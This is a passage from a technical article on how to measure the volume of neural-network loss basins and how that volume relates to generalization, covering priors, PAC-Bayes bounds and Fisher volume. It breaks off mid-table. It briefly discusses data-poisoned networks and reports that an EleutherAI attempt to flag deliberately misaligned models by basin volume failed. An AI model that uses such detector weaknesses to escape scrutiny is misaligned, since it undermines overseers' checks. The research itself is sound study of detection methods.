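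$$\rho(w) = \frac{2^{p-1}}{2^e}.$$

Since $2^e$ is at most $|w|$ and more than half of it,

$$\frac{2^{p-1}}{|w|} \le \rho(w) < \frac{2^p}{|w|}.$$

So the density is proportional to $1/|w|$, to within a factor of two. *The Entropy of Floating Point Numbers* (Daniels, D'Ambrosia and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth version of this rule, with spacing proportional to $|w|$. A density of $1/|w|$ is uniform in $\ln|w|$, and *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) accordingly describes random floating-point bit patterns as close to log-uniform over a finite range.

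In 32-bit floating-point format, region A of the one-weight example (0.5 to 1.5) contains about 12.6 million numbers and region B (9 to 11) about 2.1 million. A therefore has six times as many possible weight values as B, close to the ratio of 5.5 we got by measuring width in $\ln w$.

The floating-point count has one advantage over Lebesgue volume. Doubling the first-layer weights of a ReLU network and halving the second-layer weights changes only the exponents $e$, so the number of settings in a region stays the same unless some weights go out of range. The same rescaling multiplies Lebesgue volume by about $10^{29{,}824}$ for the small image classifier in the earlier example.

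But the count heavily favours values near zero. The 32-bit format covers 254 doublings, from about $10^{-38}$ to $10^{38}$, with equally many numbers in each, so about 46% of the numbers lie within 0.001 of zero. The interval from $-0.001$ to $0.001$ contains more than 150 times as many numbers as the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, which is 500 times as wide. Counting settings therefore strongly favours basins in which many weights can be zero. That preference may be reasonable, but it is very different from plain volume's.

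Counting does approximate Lebesgue volume in a box when the stored values are evenly spaced, as integers are. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a generalization result that holds whether or not the values are evenly spaced. They draw each weight uniformly from $Q$ allowed values, which must include zero, and bound the probability that a wide network matches a narrow "teacher" network that generated the labels. With 10 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no biases, the wide network has 11,000 weights. It matches a teacher with 5 hidden units if 1,050 of those weights take particular values, namely the 50 weights into the units that copy the teacher's and all 1,000 weights out of the hidden layer. The probability of a match is therefore at least $Q^{-1050}$, and the amount of data needed grows with minus the logarithm of this probability. The bound depends on the number of allowed values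 and not on their spacing, so it gives no reason to prefer Lebesgue volume over log-uniform volume, or the reverse.

### How volume changes with more training data

Even with an agreed measure, a basin's volume depends on the examples used to compute the loss. Fan and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of several datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), then measured each network's basin on training sets of different sizes. They measured along 500 random directions, usually with a loss cutoff of 0.1.

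Volumes almost always shrank as the dataset grew. On the image tasks, the largest radius found, $r_{\max}$, followed a power law in the number of training examples $D$:

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ depended on the network and on the method used to measure the basin. The last column of this table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in data under each exponent.

| Network and measurement | α | Radius after 1,000 times more data |
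|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 28% of the original |
| Same, loss cutoff 0.01 | −0.26 | 16% |
| Same, no filter normalization | −0.09 | 55% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 10% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 parameters, so a radius of 28% means the volume drops by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. Without filter normalization, it drops by about 61,000. Both drops are far larger than the 10,000 orders of magnitude between good and poisoned minima on house numbers, although the tasks and networks differ.

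Comparing volumes across datasets can therefore reverse the expected link between volume and generalization. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images has a much smaller basin than one trained on 60 images, but its test accuracy is higher, at 97.7% compared with 67.5%. Its basin is still smaller when both are measured on the same 60 images. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that flat minima generalize best, but not against the volume hypothesis, since training on the 60 images did lead to the larger basin.

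The result also suggests that poisoned networks may have smaller basins partly because they have to fit the poisoning set as well as their training data. Fitting extra examples tends to shrink a basin whether the labels are right or wrong. But Fan and colleagues found that wrong labels shrink it more than the same number of right ones, so the extra examples don't seem to explain the whole difference.

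Basin volume doesn't always rise with test accuracy, even when the dataset is fixed. On MNIST, smaller training batches led to larger basins and better test accuracy, as the flat-minimum idea predicts. But when Fan and colleagues extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, test accuracy rose sharply while the basin steadily shrank and the training loss barely changed.

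## The case for weighting volume by a prior

Plain volume becomes infinite when a weight can grow without limit and change nothing. Prior-weighted volume avoids this by measuring a region $A$ by the probability that a draw from the prior lands in it. For a prior with density $\rho$, this is

$$P(A) = \int_A \rho(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The prior is usually the initialization distribution, which is often a Gaussian centred on zero, with each weight independent of the others.

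Weighting by a prior gives every region a finite volume, because the volume is then a probability and cannot exceed 1. A weight that has no effect contributes a factor of exactly 1, since it can take any value. Networks with dead units can therefore be compared without finding a common set of free weights to leave out. *Hessian and Basin volume* roughly approximates this volume for bowl-shaped basins by adding a constant of order $1/\sigma^2$ to every curvature, where $\sigma$ is the prior's standard deviation. A direction with zero curvature then contributes a width of about $\sigma$ instead of an infinite width.

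A Gaussian prior also reverses the effect of rescaling a ReLU network. Multiplying the first layer of the small image classifier by 1.1, and dividing the second by 1.1, made its basin $10^{4101}$ times larger in plain volume. But it also moves 100,352 weights to where the prior is thinner. Suppose the mean squared weight in each layer equals the prior variance. Scaling a layer of $n$ weights by $\alpha$ then changes the log probability of a small basin by about

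$$n\left(\ln\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2 - 1}{2}\right),$$

which is negative for every positive $\alpha$ except 1. Adding up the two layers, the rescaled basin is about $10^{427}$ times less probable than the original. This fits the finding that training tends to lead away from lopsided networks.

### From choosing coordinates to choosing a prior

Prior-weighted volume does change under that symmetry, but it doesn't change under reparameterization, provided the prior changes coordinates along with the weights. In new coordinates $\psi = \varphi(\theta)$ the density becomes

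$$\hat\rho(\psi) = \frac{\rho(\theta)}{\left|\det J(\theta)\right|}.$$

Where a reparameterization stretches space, the density falls by the same factor, so the probability of the region stays the same. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the peak of the density can still move, which matters when searching for the single most probable setting of the weights.

In the one-weight example, the loss is low in region A, where $w$ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and in region B, where $w$ is between 9 and 11. If the prior on $w$ is exponential with mean $M$, its density in the coordinate $u = \ln w$ is $\frac{1}{M}e^{u - e^u/M}$. Integrating over $u$ gives each region the same probability as integrating over $w$.

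| Prior on w | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 5 | 0.164 | 0.054 |
| Exponential, mean 20 | 0.048 | 0.061 |

Switching between $w$ and $u$ can no longer reverse the order of A and B, but changing the prior's mean does. The order therefore still depends on a choice, now the choice of prior. The advantage is that a prior is a definite claim about which weights are likely, which people can state and defend.

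### A link to generalization

Prior-weighted volume appears directly in proofs about generalization from PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory. These proofs bound a classifier's error on new data without assuming that the prior is true.

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, begins with a countable list of classifiers. The guarantee for each one gets weaker as $\ln(1/p)$ grows, where $p$ is its prior probability. This fails for neural networks with continuous weights, because any single setting has probability zero. McAllester's main theorem therefore replaces the single classifier with a distribution $Q$ over classifiers. For losses between 0 and 1 and $m$ independent training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

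$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln m + 2}{2m-1}} .$$

Here $L(Q)$ is the average loss on new data for networks drawn from $Q$, and $\hat L(Q)$ is their average loss on the training data.

Now let $Q$ be the prior restricted to a basin $A$. Its density is $\rho/P(A)$ inside the basin and zero outside, so the ratio of the two densities is $1/P(A)$ everywhere in $A$, and

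$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \ln\frac{1}{P(A)} = -\ln P(A).$$

A basin with a larger prior-weighted volume therefore has a stronger guarantee. With 60,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, a basin of probability $10^{-514}$ has an average error at most 10 percentage points above its training error. If the training error is zero, a bound in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) gives a stronger guarantee because it has no square root. With its free constant set to one half, it limits the same basin's average error to about 4%.

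The prior must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. The basin can depend on the data, because the theorem covers every $Q$ at once. If the prior could also depend on the data, we could put all its mass inside the basin of a network that had memorized random labels. Then $-\ln P(A)$ would be zero, and the bound would wrongly imply that this network generalizes. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) explains the KL term as a replacement for $\ln M$, the penalty for picking the best of $M$ classifiers after seeing the data.

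The theorem doesn't guarantee that a small basin will generalize well, but that is no reason to expect it to generalize badly. Useful bounds, meaning those below 1, are also hard to get for large networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy found the first useful bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples, but they did it by searching for a $Q$ that made the bound small. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) finds only limited connections between the best PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning and actual generalization.

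The set $A$ also need not be limited to one basin, because adding more weight settings that fit the data increases $P(A)$ and improves the bound. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) notes that its bound, translated into parameter space, would need a $Q$ that covers the whole region of zero training error. That bound uses probabilities of functions, which are a different candidate for volume.

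### Separating volume from distance

Scherlis and Belrose derive a description length that shows how a Gaussian prior modifies plain volume. They treat the basin as a collection of networks, spread uniformly over $A$, and count the information needed to specify a network from it to someone who knows the prior. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the answer in nats is

$$\tfrac{n}{2}\ln 2\pi + \tfrac12 \ln\det\Sigma + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta\right] - \ln\mathrm{vol}(A).$$

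The first two terms are the same for every basin. The last term is the plain log volume. The remaining term is half the average squared distance from the origin, with each weight measured in units of its own prior standard deviation. A weight one standard deviation from zero adds 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, and a weight ten standard deviations from zero adds 72 bits. So a basin has a short description if it is wide and close to the origin, and a wide basin far from the origin can have a longer description than a narrow one nearby. The full description length also includes the bits needed to encode the training data using the networks in the basin.

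This formula never gives less than $-\ln P(A)$, and the two are equal only if the prior density is constant across the basin. If a weight can take any value without moving the network out of the basin, the formula can't be applied, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite range. $P(A)$ is still defined and has a factor of 1 for that weight. Scherlis and Belrose estimate $P(A)$ itself in their experiments.

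### What the measurements found

Scherlis and Belrose use the same random-direction method as Huang and colleagues, but they stop where the average KL divergence reaches 0.01 nats and integrate the Gaussian density along each line. They can find the basin's long axes more often by preconditioning, which means stretching the random directions towards those that look flat and correcting for the uneven sampling.

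They measured the basin of their 4,810-parameter digits network with 3,000 random directions and several preconditioners. Preconditioning with the diagonal of the Hessian or with Adam's running averages of squared gradients gave a much larger volume estimate than using unweighted directions. The full Hessian made little difference, even though it contains more information than its diagonal, and they don't know why. They treat larger estimates as more accurate because the chance of overestimating by $k$ orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-k}$.

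The second network was a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Scherlis and Belrose compared it with a poisoned version, which generalized worse and had a smaller basin, with or without preconditioning. The poisoned network's basin was still smaller when they measured KL divergence on ordinary training images, where the two networks perform equally well. So the measurement can detect poor generalization without using the images that reveal it, at least in networks poisoned this way.

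However, the poisoned network had the larger basin for much of the run, even though its loss was worse on all the datasets. Its basin became the smaller one only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets began to diverge strongly. Poisoning probably slowed learning at first and later caused overfitting. Basin volume seems to reflect how much a network has learned, so comparing two networks' volumes makes sense only if they fit the training data about equally well.

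The basin volume of the language model Pythia 31M also declined during training, quickly at first and then smoothly as the model improved. An untrained network has a much larger basin than a trained one, so a larger basin alone is not a reason to prefer a network.

These basins are also far too small for the PAC-Bayes guarantee to be informative. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, McAllester's bound falls below 1 only if the basin's probability is above about $10^{-43{,}400}$. For ConvNeXt, the estimated exponent is in the negative millions. So although the experiments support a correlation between volume and generalization, the theorem doesn't explain it.

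Later tests were less encouraging. EleutherAI, the research organization where Scherlis and Belrose did this work, trained small networks on modular addition with different activation functions. Networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother activation, had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks went on to generalize. In a second follow-up, EleutherAI used volume to look for unusual inputs and for models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less under weight noise than those of normal models, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Flagging inputs with small volumes as unusual scored 0.38, where guessing scores 0.5. EleutherAI has no plans to continue this research. Neither follow-up directly tests whether training favours large basins, but both count against volume as a general-purpose measure of complexity.

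### Thirty-nine bits per parameter

The Pythia estimate, a probability of about 1 in $10^{3.6\times10^8}$ or 1.2 billion bits, is easier to judge per parameter:

$$\frac{1.2\times10^9}{31\times10^6} \approx 39 \text{ bits}.$$

The weight file on EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* page specifies the network exactly, using 16 bits per parameter. The estimate for specifying it only approximately is 39 bits per parameter, which exceeds the network's true information content by at least 23 bits. The excess could come from the prior, the estimator or both.

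The prior adds to the description length if training has moved the weights far from where they started. By the description-length formula, weights with a typical size of 5.6 prior standard deviations would add 23 bits each. Scherlis and Belrose don't report how much of their estimate comes from this distance, so we can't tell how close Pythia's weights are to that size.

The estimator contributes if it misses long directions, and Pythia has many of them. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* page lists 4.7 million non-embedding parameters for the 31M model. The other 26 million or so are in two embedding tables, one for reading tokens (words or pieces of words) and one for predicting them. Each table has a row of 256 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens. Scherlis and Belrose measured KL divergence on a text of 10,926 tokens, so at least 39,000 rows of the reading table had no effect on the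 result. Those rows contain about 10 million free parameters, a third of the model, and the exact $P(A)$ needs no bits for them.

If a third of a basin's directions are free and the others all have the same radius, nearly every random direction gives an estimate that assigns as many bits to the free parameters as to the constrained ones. If this happened with Pythia, correcting it would reduce 39 bits to about 26. Preconditioning may already have corrected some of it, though it increased the Pythia estimates only modestly. Explaining the remaining excess of 10 bits would require weights about 3.7 prior standard deviations from zero, or more long directions that the estimator missed.

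The 16-bit file can also be read as a different prior, under which each weight is equally likely to take any 16-bit pattern. That prior produces exactly the stored network with probability $2^{-16 \times 31{,}000{,}000}$, or about $10^{-149{,}000{,}000}$. This probability is more than 200 million orders of magnitude above the estimate for the whole basin under the initialization prior.

### Which prior?

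This is the main objection to prior-weighted volume. Even if everyone agrees on a Gaussian centred on zero, its width matters enormously. Take a small basin with plain volume $V$ around $n$ weights whose root-mean-square size is $s$. If the prior has standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight, then

$$\ln P \approx \ln V - \tfrac{n}{2}\ln 2\pi - n\ln\sigma - \frac{n s^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The probability is highest when $\sigma = s$. Doubling $\sigma$ from there lowers $\ln P$ by 0.318 per weight, which for a million weights makes the basin less probable by a factor of $10^{138{,}000}$. Halving $\sigma$ instead lowers the probability by a factor of $10^{350{,}000}$, because the weights are then two standard deviations from the mean.

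Much of this cancels when we compare two basins:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx \ln\frac{V_A}{V_B} - \frac{n\,(s_A^2 - s_B^2)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the two networks have weights of the same overall size, the width of the prior doesn't affect the comparison. Otherwise, changing the width can change which basin has the larger prior-weighted volume. Suppose each network has a million weights, A's basin has $10^{10{,}000}$ times the plain volume of B's, and A's weights have a typical size of 1.1 compared with 1 for B.

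| Prior standard deviation | Factor due to distance | P(A)/P(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-45{,}600}$ | $10^{-35{,}600}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-5{,}070}$ | $10^{4{,}930}$ |
| Very wide | close to 1 | close to $10^{10{,}000}$ |

When both basins are bounded, the ratio of their prior-weighted volumes approaches the ratio of their plain volumes as the prior gets wider, so using plain volume amounts to using an extremely wide prior. Free weights are still a problem, because once the prior is much wider than B's basin, doubling the prior's width multiplies A's volume relative to B's by 2 for every weight that is free in A but constrained in B, just as doubling the size of a box did.

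The initialization distribution is the natural choice of prior, because training starts there and choosing it doesn't require the data. But trained weights may be much larger than initial ones. *Hessian and Basin volume* raises the possibility of matching the Gaussian to the expected final size of the weights instead, and the question of what to do if that size peaks partway through training. The shape of the initialization distribution can also be a problem. EleutherAI's networks used PyTorch's default, which draws weights uniformly from a bounded range, so a basin entirely outside that range has probability zero, however wide it is.

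Another option is to centre the Gaussian on the trained weights. This removes the penalty for distance, but the prior then depends on the training data, so the PAC-Bayes guarantee no longer applies. Each trained network also has its own measure, so it is unclear what comparing two networks' volumes would mean.

PAC-Bayes theory does let us choose the prior's width with only a small penalty. We can list $K$ widths in advance, use whichever gives the best bound, and add $\ln K$ to the KL term. Trying 1,000 widths adds only 6.9 nats. Dziugaite and Roy chose the variance of their prior this way. But this procedure only keeps the bound valid and doesn't determine which width ranks two basins correctly.

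### The same Gaussian on two parameterizations

A prior can also change without anyone intending it. In the standard parameterization, the trainable numbers are the weights $W$ that multiply a layer's inputs, and initialization draws them with variance $\sigma_w^2/h$, where $h$ is the number of inputs. The NTK parameterization takes its name from the neural tangent kernel, a tool for studying very wide networks. It trains numbers $w$ with variance 1 and puts the scaling into the network:

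$$W = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{h}}\, w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) notes that the network's outputs have the same distribution at the start of training under these two initializations. Corresponding basins also have the same probability, because the prior changes to match the new coordinates.

Suppose we put a Gaussian prior with variance 1 on the trainable parameters in both versions. Take a layer with 256 inputs, 256 outputs and $\sigma_w = 1$. The weights $W$ then have a standard deviation of $1/16$ in the NTK version and 1 in the standard version. For a small basin around weights of typical size $1/16$, the NTK version gives a log density 2.27 nats higher per weight. Over the layer's 65,536 weights, this makes the same basin about $10^{64{,}700}$ times more probable. So "a unit Gaussian prior" doesn't specify a volume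 unless we also say which parameters it applies to.

Kristiadi and colleagues illustrate this mistake with a Gaussian of variance $1/4$ on both sets of parameters, and argue that the two versions are different architectures with different priors, not reparameterizations of each other. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) instead calls the change a reparameterization, because it adjusts the initialization to keep the distribution of networks the same. Under either description, two priors agree on volume only if they give the same distribution over the weights $W$ that the layer actually uses.

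Two parameterizations with the same prior can still train differently. A gradient step in $w$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves $W$ as far as a step in $W$ with learning rate $\eta\sigma_w^2/h$. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) shows that the NTK parameterization is equivalent to the standard one with a different learning rate for each layer. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) notes that the two generally train differently unless the learning rates are adjusted to compensate. Prior-weighted volume is the same for both parameterizations, so it can't explain any difference in where training ends up.

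## The case for Fisher and Jeffreys volume

Ranking basins by prior-weighted volume requires choosing a prior, and the ranking can depend on that choice. Fisher volume, also called Jeffreys volume, instead derives the measure from the network's outputs. The distance between two weight settings depends on how much their output distributions differ, not on how much the weights themselves differ.

### The volume element

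A classifier with weights $\theta$ gives each input $x_i$ a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x_i)$ for each label $y$. *Deep Reference Priors* (2022) writes out the Fisher information matrix for such a model:

$$F_{kl}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x_i)\, \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_k}\, \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_l}.$$

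The inner sum weights each label by the network's own probability for it, so computing $F$ takes inputs but no correct labels. If we shift the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$. The Jeffreys volume of a region $R$ is

$$\mu_J(R) = \int_R \sqrt{\det F(\theta)}\; d\theta .$$

Dividing by the volume of the whole parameter space, when that is finite, gives a probability distribution called the Jeffreys prior.

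This volume is the same in any coordinates. In new coordinates $\psi$ with Jacobian matrix $J$, the Fisher matrix becomes $\hat F = J^{-\top} F J^{-1}$ by the chain rule, so

$$\sqrt{\det \hat F}\; d\psi = \frac{\sqrt{\det F}}{|\det J|}\,\cdot\,|\det J|\; d\theta = \sqrt{\det F}\; d\theta .$$

In the one-weight example, suppose the network's prediction is a normal distribution with mean $w$ and variance 1. Then $F = 1$ in the coordinate $w$, and region B (9 to 11) is twice the size of region A (0.5 to 1.5). In the coordinate $u = \ln w$, the Fisher information is $e^{2u}$, so the density is $e^u$ and B is still twice the size of A. If the mean were $\ln w$ instead, A would be 5.5 times the size of B in both coordinates. The ranking therefore depends on how the weight affects the network's predictions, and no longer on which coordinate the program uses to store it.

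Other metrics give equally invariant volumes, so invariance alone doesn't single out Jeffreys volume. What it counts is a better argument for using it.

### Counting distinguishable networks

In *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, Balasubramanian (1997) argued that someone with no special knowledge should choose a prior that treats all distributions, rather than all parameter settings, as equally likely. Many settings give almost the same distribution, so we need a way to count distributions without counting near-copies separately.

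Suppose we see $N$ examples drawn from one of two distributions and have to guess which. By Stein's lemma, if we hold the rate of one kind of mistake below a fixed limit, the lowest possible rate of the other falls roughly as $e^{-ND}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions. They are therefore hard to tell apart when $D$ is below $\kappa/N$, where the constant $\kappa$ depends on the error rates we accept. Around any $\theta$, the parameter settings that are hard to tell from it fill an ellipsoid whose ordinary volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det F}$. Balasubramanian covered parameter space with these ellipsoids and counted each one once. The number of ellipsoids in a small region of ordinary volume $U$ is then roughly proportional to $U\sqrt{\det F}$, which is the region's Jeffreys volume.

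For example, a coin with probability $p$ of heads has Fisher information $1/(p(1-p))$ per toss, so the Jeffreys length of an interval from $a$ to $b$ is $2(\arcsin\sqrt b - \arcsin\sqrt a)$. The interval from 0.5 to 0.6 has length 0.20 and the interval from 0.9 to 1 has length 0.64, although both are 0.1 wide in $p$. In log-odds, the first is 0.41 wide and the second is infinitely wide. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) explain in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* that the Fisher metric measures distance in standard deviations of the data. For 100 tosses, the lengths are multiplied by $\sqrt{100}$, which puts 0.5 and 0.6 two standard deviations apart. The usual calculation gives the same answer, since the expected numbers of heads, 50 and 60, differ by 10 and the standard deviation for a fair coin is 5. The full range from $p=0$ to $p=1$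 is about 31 standard deviations long.

Mattingly and colleagues describe a second justification from statistics, due to Bernardo. Under mild assumptions, starting from the Jeffreys prior maximizes how much we expect to learn about the parameters as the amount of data goes to infinity.

*Jeffrey's prior sampling of deep sigmoidal networks* (2017) samples neural networks from the Jeffreys prior to explore the outputs they can produce, because this prior, unlike a Gaussian prior, weights volume in parameter space by volume in output space. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, object that the Jeffreys prior counts equivalent networks more than once, since many small changes to the weights leave the predictions unchanged.

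### Complexity as a ratio of volumes

Balasubramanian used the measure to compare families of models, such as all the networks with one architecture. The score for a family is the probability it gives to the data when the weights follow the Jeffreys prior. For large $N$, minus the logarithm of this probability is approximately

$$N L(\theta^*) + \ln \frac{\mu_J(\Theta)}{(2\pi/N)^{n/2}\sqrt{\det F/\det H}} ,$$

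where $L$ is the average loss, $\theta^*$ the best-fitting weights, $H$ the Hessian of $L$ there, and $\Theta$ the whole parameter space.

The first term measures fit and the second measures complexity. In the denominator, $(2\pi/N)^{n/2}/\sqrt{\det H}$ is the ordinary volume of the region of well-fitting weights, as in the Laplace estimate, and the factor $\sqrt{\det F}$ converts it to Jeffreys volume. Complexity is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the whole family's Jeffreys volume to the Jeffreys volume of the part that fits. If a coin lands heads 50 times in 100, the total volume is $\pi$ and the part that fits is about 0.25, so the ratio is 12.5. The exact calculation gives 12.6.

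This argument is about families, but Balasubramanian also suggested applying it to different minima of one model. The factor $\sqrt{\det F/\det H}$ is larger when more distinguishable distributions near the minimum fit the data. With few examples, a minimum with a larger factor may be preferable because the result depends less on the exact choice of parameters. The factor is therefore a natural candidate for measuring basin volume.

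The formula fails for large networks. Its complexity term includes $\tfrac n2\ln\tfrac{N}{2\pi}$, which is 4.6 million nats for a network with $n = 10^6$ weights and the $N = 60{,}000$ training images of MNIST. Listing the labels takes only 138,000 nats, at $\ln 10$ each, so the formula would rule out the network however well it fitted the data.

Sun and Nielsen's answer is to count only the directions that change the network's predictions. They call the rank of $F$ at a point its local dimensionality, and prove that it is at most

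$$\min\big(n,\ (m-1)N\big)$$

for a classifier with $m$ labels. Each input has $m$ probabilities that add up to 1, so its output can change in only $m-1$ independent ways. For the ConvNeXt classifier that Scherlis and Belrose measured, with 3.4 million parameters, 10 labels and 50,000 training images, the rank on those images is at most 450,000. At least 87% of the directions in its parameter space have zero Fisher information.

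In Sun and Nielsen's formulas, a direction adds almost nothing to complexity if its Fisher eigenvalue is far below $1/N$, so a network can gain parameters of this kind without becoming more complex. Copies made by swapping hidden units don't change the complexity either, because they multiply the top and bottom of the ratio by the same number. The result explains how a network with millions of weights could have a short description, but Sun and Nielsen left experiments to future work.

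The version based on Jeffreys volume requires the assumption that parameter space splits into one part where $F$ is non-singular and another where it is zero, and the integral is taken over the first part only. The paper acknowledges that the rank of $F$ varies from place to place and that coordinates giving such a split may not exist, even near a single point.

### Networks with a singular Fisher matrix

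They needed that assumption because a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has determinant zero. In a ReLU network, the rescaling symmetry gives $F$ a zero eigenvalue for each hidden unit, so $\sqrt{\det F}$ is zero at every weight setting and every region has Jeffreys volume zero. Jeffreys volume therefore can't rank the network's basins, just as plain volume couldn't when the volumes were infinite.

In an earlier version of their paper, *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, Sun and Nielsen distinguish singularity caused by the architecture from singularity caused by having too few examples. Rescaling and duplicate hidden units cause the first kind, which remains however many inputs we use. Each of the three main repairs gives up a property that made Jeffreys volume attractive.

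**Damping** adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $F$, making the density $\sqrt{\det(F + \alpha I)}$. This density is positive everywhere and approaches plain volume, up to a constant factor, as $\alpha$ grows. But Kristiadi and colleagues note that damping breaks the link between the metric on the weights and distances between output distributions. The identity matrix is also tied to one set of coordinates. The volume stays invariant if we transform $\alpha I$ along with $F$, but not if we add a new $\alpha I$ in each set of coordinates, and transforming it gives the original weights a special role again.

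Damping also makes the volume infinite again, because each free weight, such as one leading out of a dead unit, contributes $\sqrt\alpha$ per unit of length over an infinite range. Even for bounded regions, the ranking of networks by volume can depend on $\alpha$. If network A has 1,000 more zero directions than network B, dividing $\alpha$ by 100 divides the ratio of A's volume to B's by about $10^{1000}$.

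**Pseudo-determinants** multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues of $F$, so there is no $\alpha$ to choose, but the Jacobian factors no longer cancel. Suppose the outputs depend on $\theta_1$ but not on $\theta_2$, and we replace $\theta_2$ by $2\theta_2$. The nonzero eigenvalue stays the same, but the area of every region doubles. A nonlinear stretch of $\theta_2$ would change some regions more than others, and so could change their ranking.

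The density also jumps when an eigenvalue reaches zero. An eigenvalue of $10^{-20}$ multiplies the density by $10^{-10}$, but an eigenvalue of exactly zero is omitted and has no effect. In practice, someone has to decide which computed eigenvalues count as zero. Kristiadi and colleagues observe that the pseudoinverse, which also ignores zero eigenvalues, appears mostly in theoretical work, while practitioners use damping because it is numerically stable.

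**Effective-parameter manifolds** remove the redundant directions from weight space. Roy and colleagues treat two weight settings as the same point if a smooth path connects them and the predictions on the training inputs stay constant along it. They measure distance with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which for a standard classifier is $F$ times the number of examples. They prove that two settings are at distance zero exactly when such a path exists. They also construct a surface around any trained network on which every small movement changes some prediction. The nonzero part of the matrix is a proper metric on this surface, so it defines a volume there.

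This has worked well for sampling weights. On MNIST, Roy and colleagues got 14.6% accuracy with weights drawn from an ordinary Laplace approximation and 98.7% with weights drawn by a random walk on the effective-parameter surface. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 71.7% and 90.5%. Sampling methods can therefore lose a lot of accuracy when they ignore the directions that don't change the predictions, but these experiments don't test whether volume on the surface predicts generalization.

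The construction requires the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights to have full rank. It also merges only networks connected by a continuous path, so two copies that differ by a swap of hidden units can remain separate points. For basin volume, the most serious problem is that it treats networks as equivalent if they agree on the training inputs, even if they disagree on new ones. We can't use a measure that doesn't distinguish those networks to explain why training finds one that generalizes. Any Fisher volume computed only from the training inputs has this problem, and using more inputs reduces the problem.

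### Directions that barely matter

Removing the directions with exactly zero Fisher information leaves those where it is almost zero, and these can dominate the volume. Mattingly and colleagues give the example of a cone-shaped parameter space. One parameter, running from 0 to 1, has a large effect, with its two ends 50 standard deviations apart. The other $n$ parameters form a sphere whose diameter grows along the cone but never exceeds one standard deviation, so an experiment can hardly detect them.

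Jeffreys volume still multiplies in the size of that sphere, which gives the main parameter $t$ the density

$$(n+1)\,t^n .$$

With 100 irrelevant parameters, 99.998% of the volume lies where $t$ is above 0.9. No observation could justify this bias, and adding more irrelevant parameters makes it stronger. Mattingly and colleagues propose a different prior that depends on the amount of data. It places weight on separate points that the data can barely distinguish, and ignores directions that the data can't resolve. Like the Jeffreys prior, it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

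The example is relevant to neural networks because they have many directions with small Fisher eigenvalues. Comparing basins by Jeffreys volume may partly compare their widths along directions that barely affect the outputs.

### Why small neighbourhoods all have the same volume

Suppose none of these problems arises, and $F$ is non-singular everywhere. Jeffreys volume then has a different defect as a measure of basins. Take the KL neighbourhood with cutoff $\varepsilon$ around any network. For small $\varepsilon$ it is the ellipsoid

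$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta < \varepsilon ,$$

whose radii are $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. Multiplying the radii together, and writing $V_n$ for the volume of the $n$-dimensional unit ball, gives an ordinary volume of $V_n(2\varepsilon)^{n/2}/\sqrt{\det F}$. The Jeffreys density is $\sqrt{\det F}$, and it is nearly constant across a small ellipsoid. The Jeffreys volume is therefore

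$$\sqrt{\det F}\cdot\frac{V_n(2\varepsilon)^{n/2}}{\sqrt{\det F}} = V_n(2\varepsilon)^{n/2},$$

which is the same for every network with $n$ parameters.

Balasubramanian's derivation of Jeffreys volume assumes that each ellipsoid of indistinguishable distributions should have the same size wherever it lies. A KL neighbourhood is one of those ellipsoids, so finding that its Jeffreys volume is the same everywhere only repeats the assumption.

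The table shows the effect for two coins, using the ellipsoid formula with a cutoff of 0.005 nats.

| Probability of heads | Width in probability | Width in log-odds | Jeffreys length |
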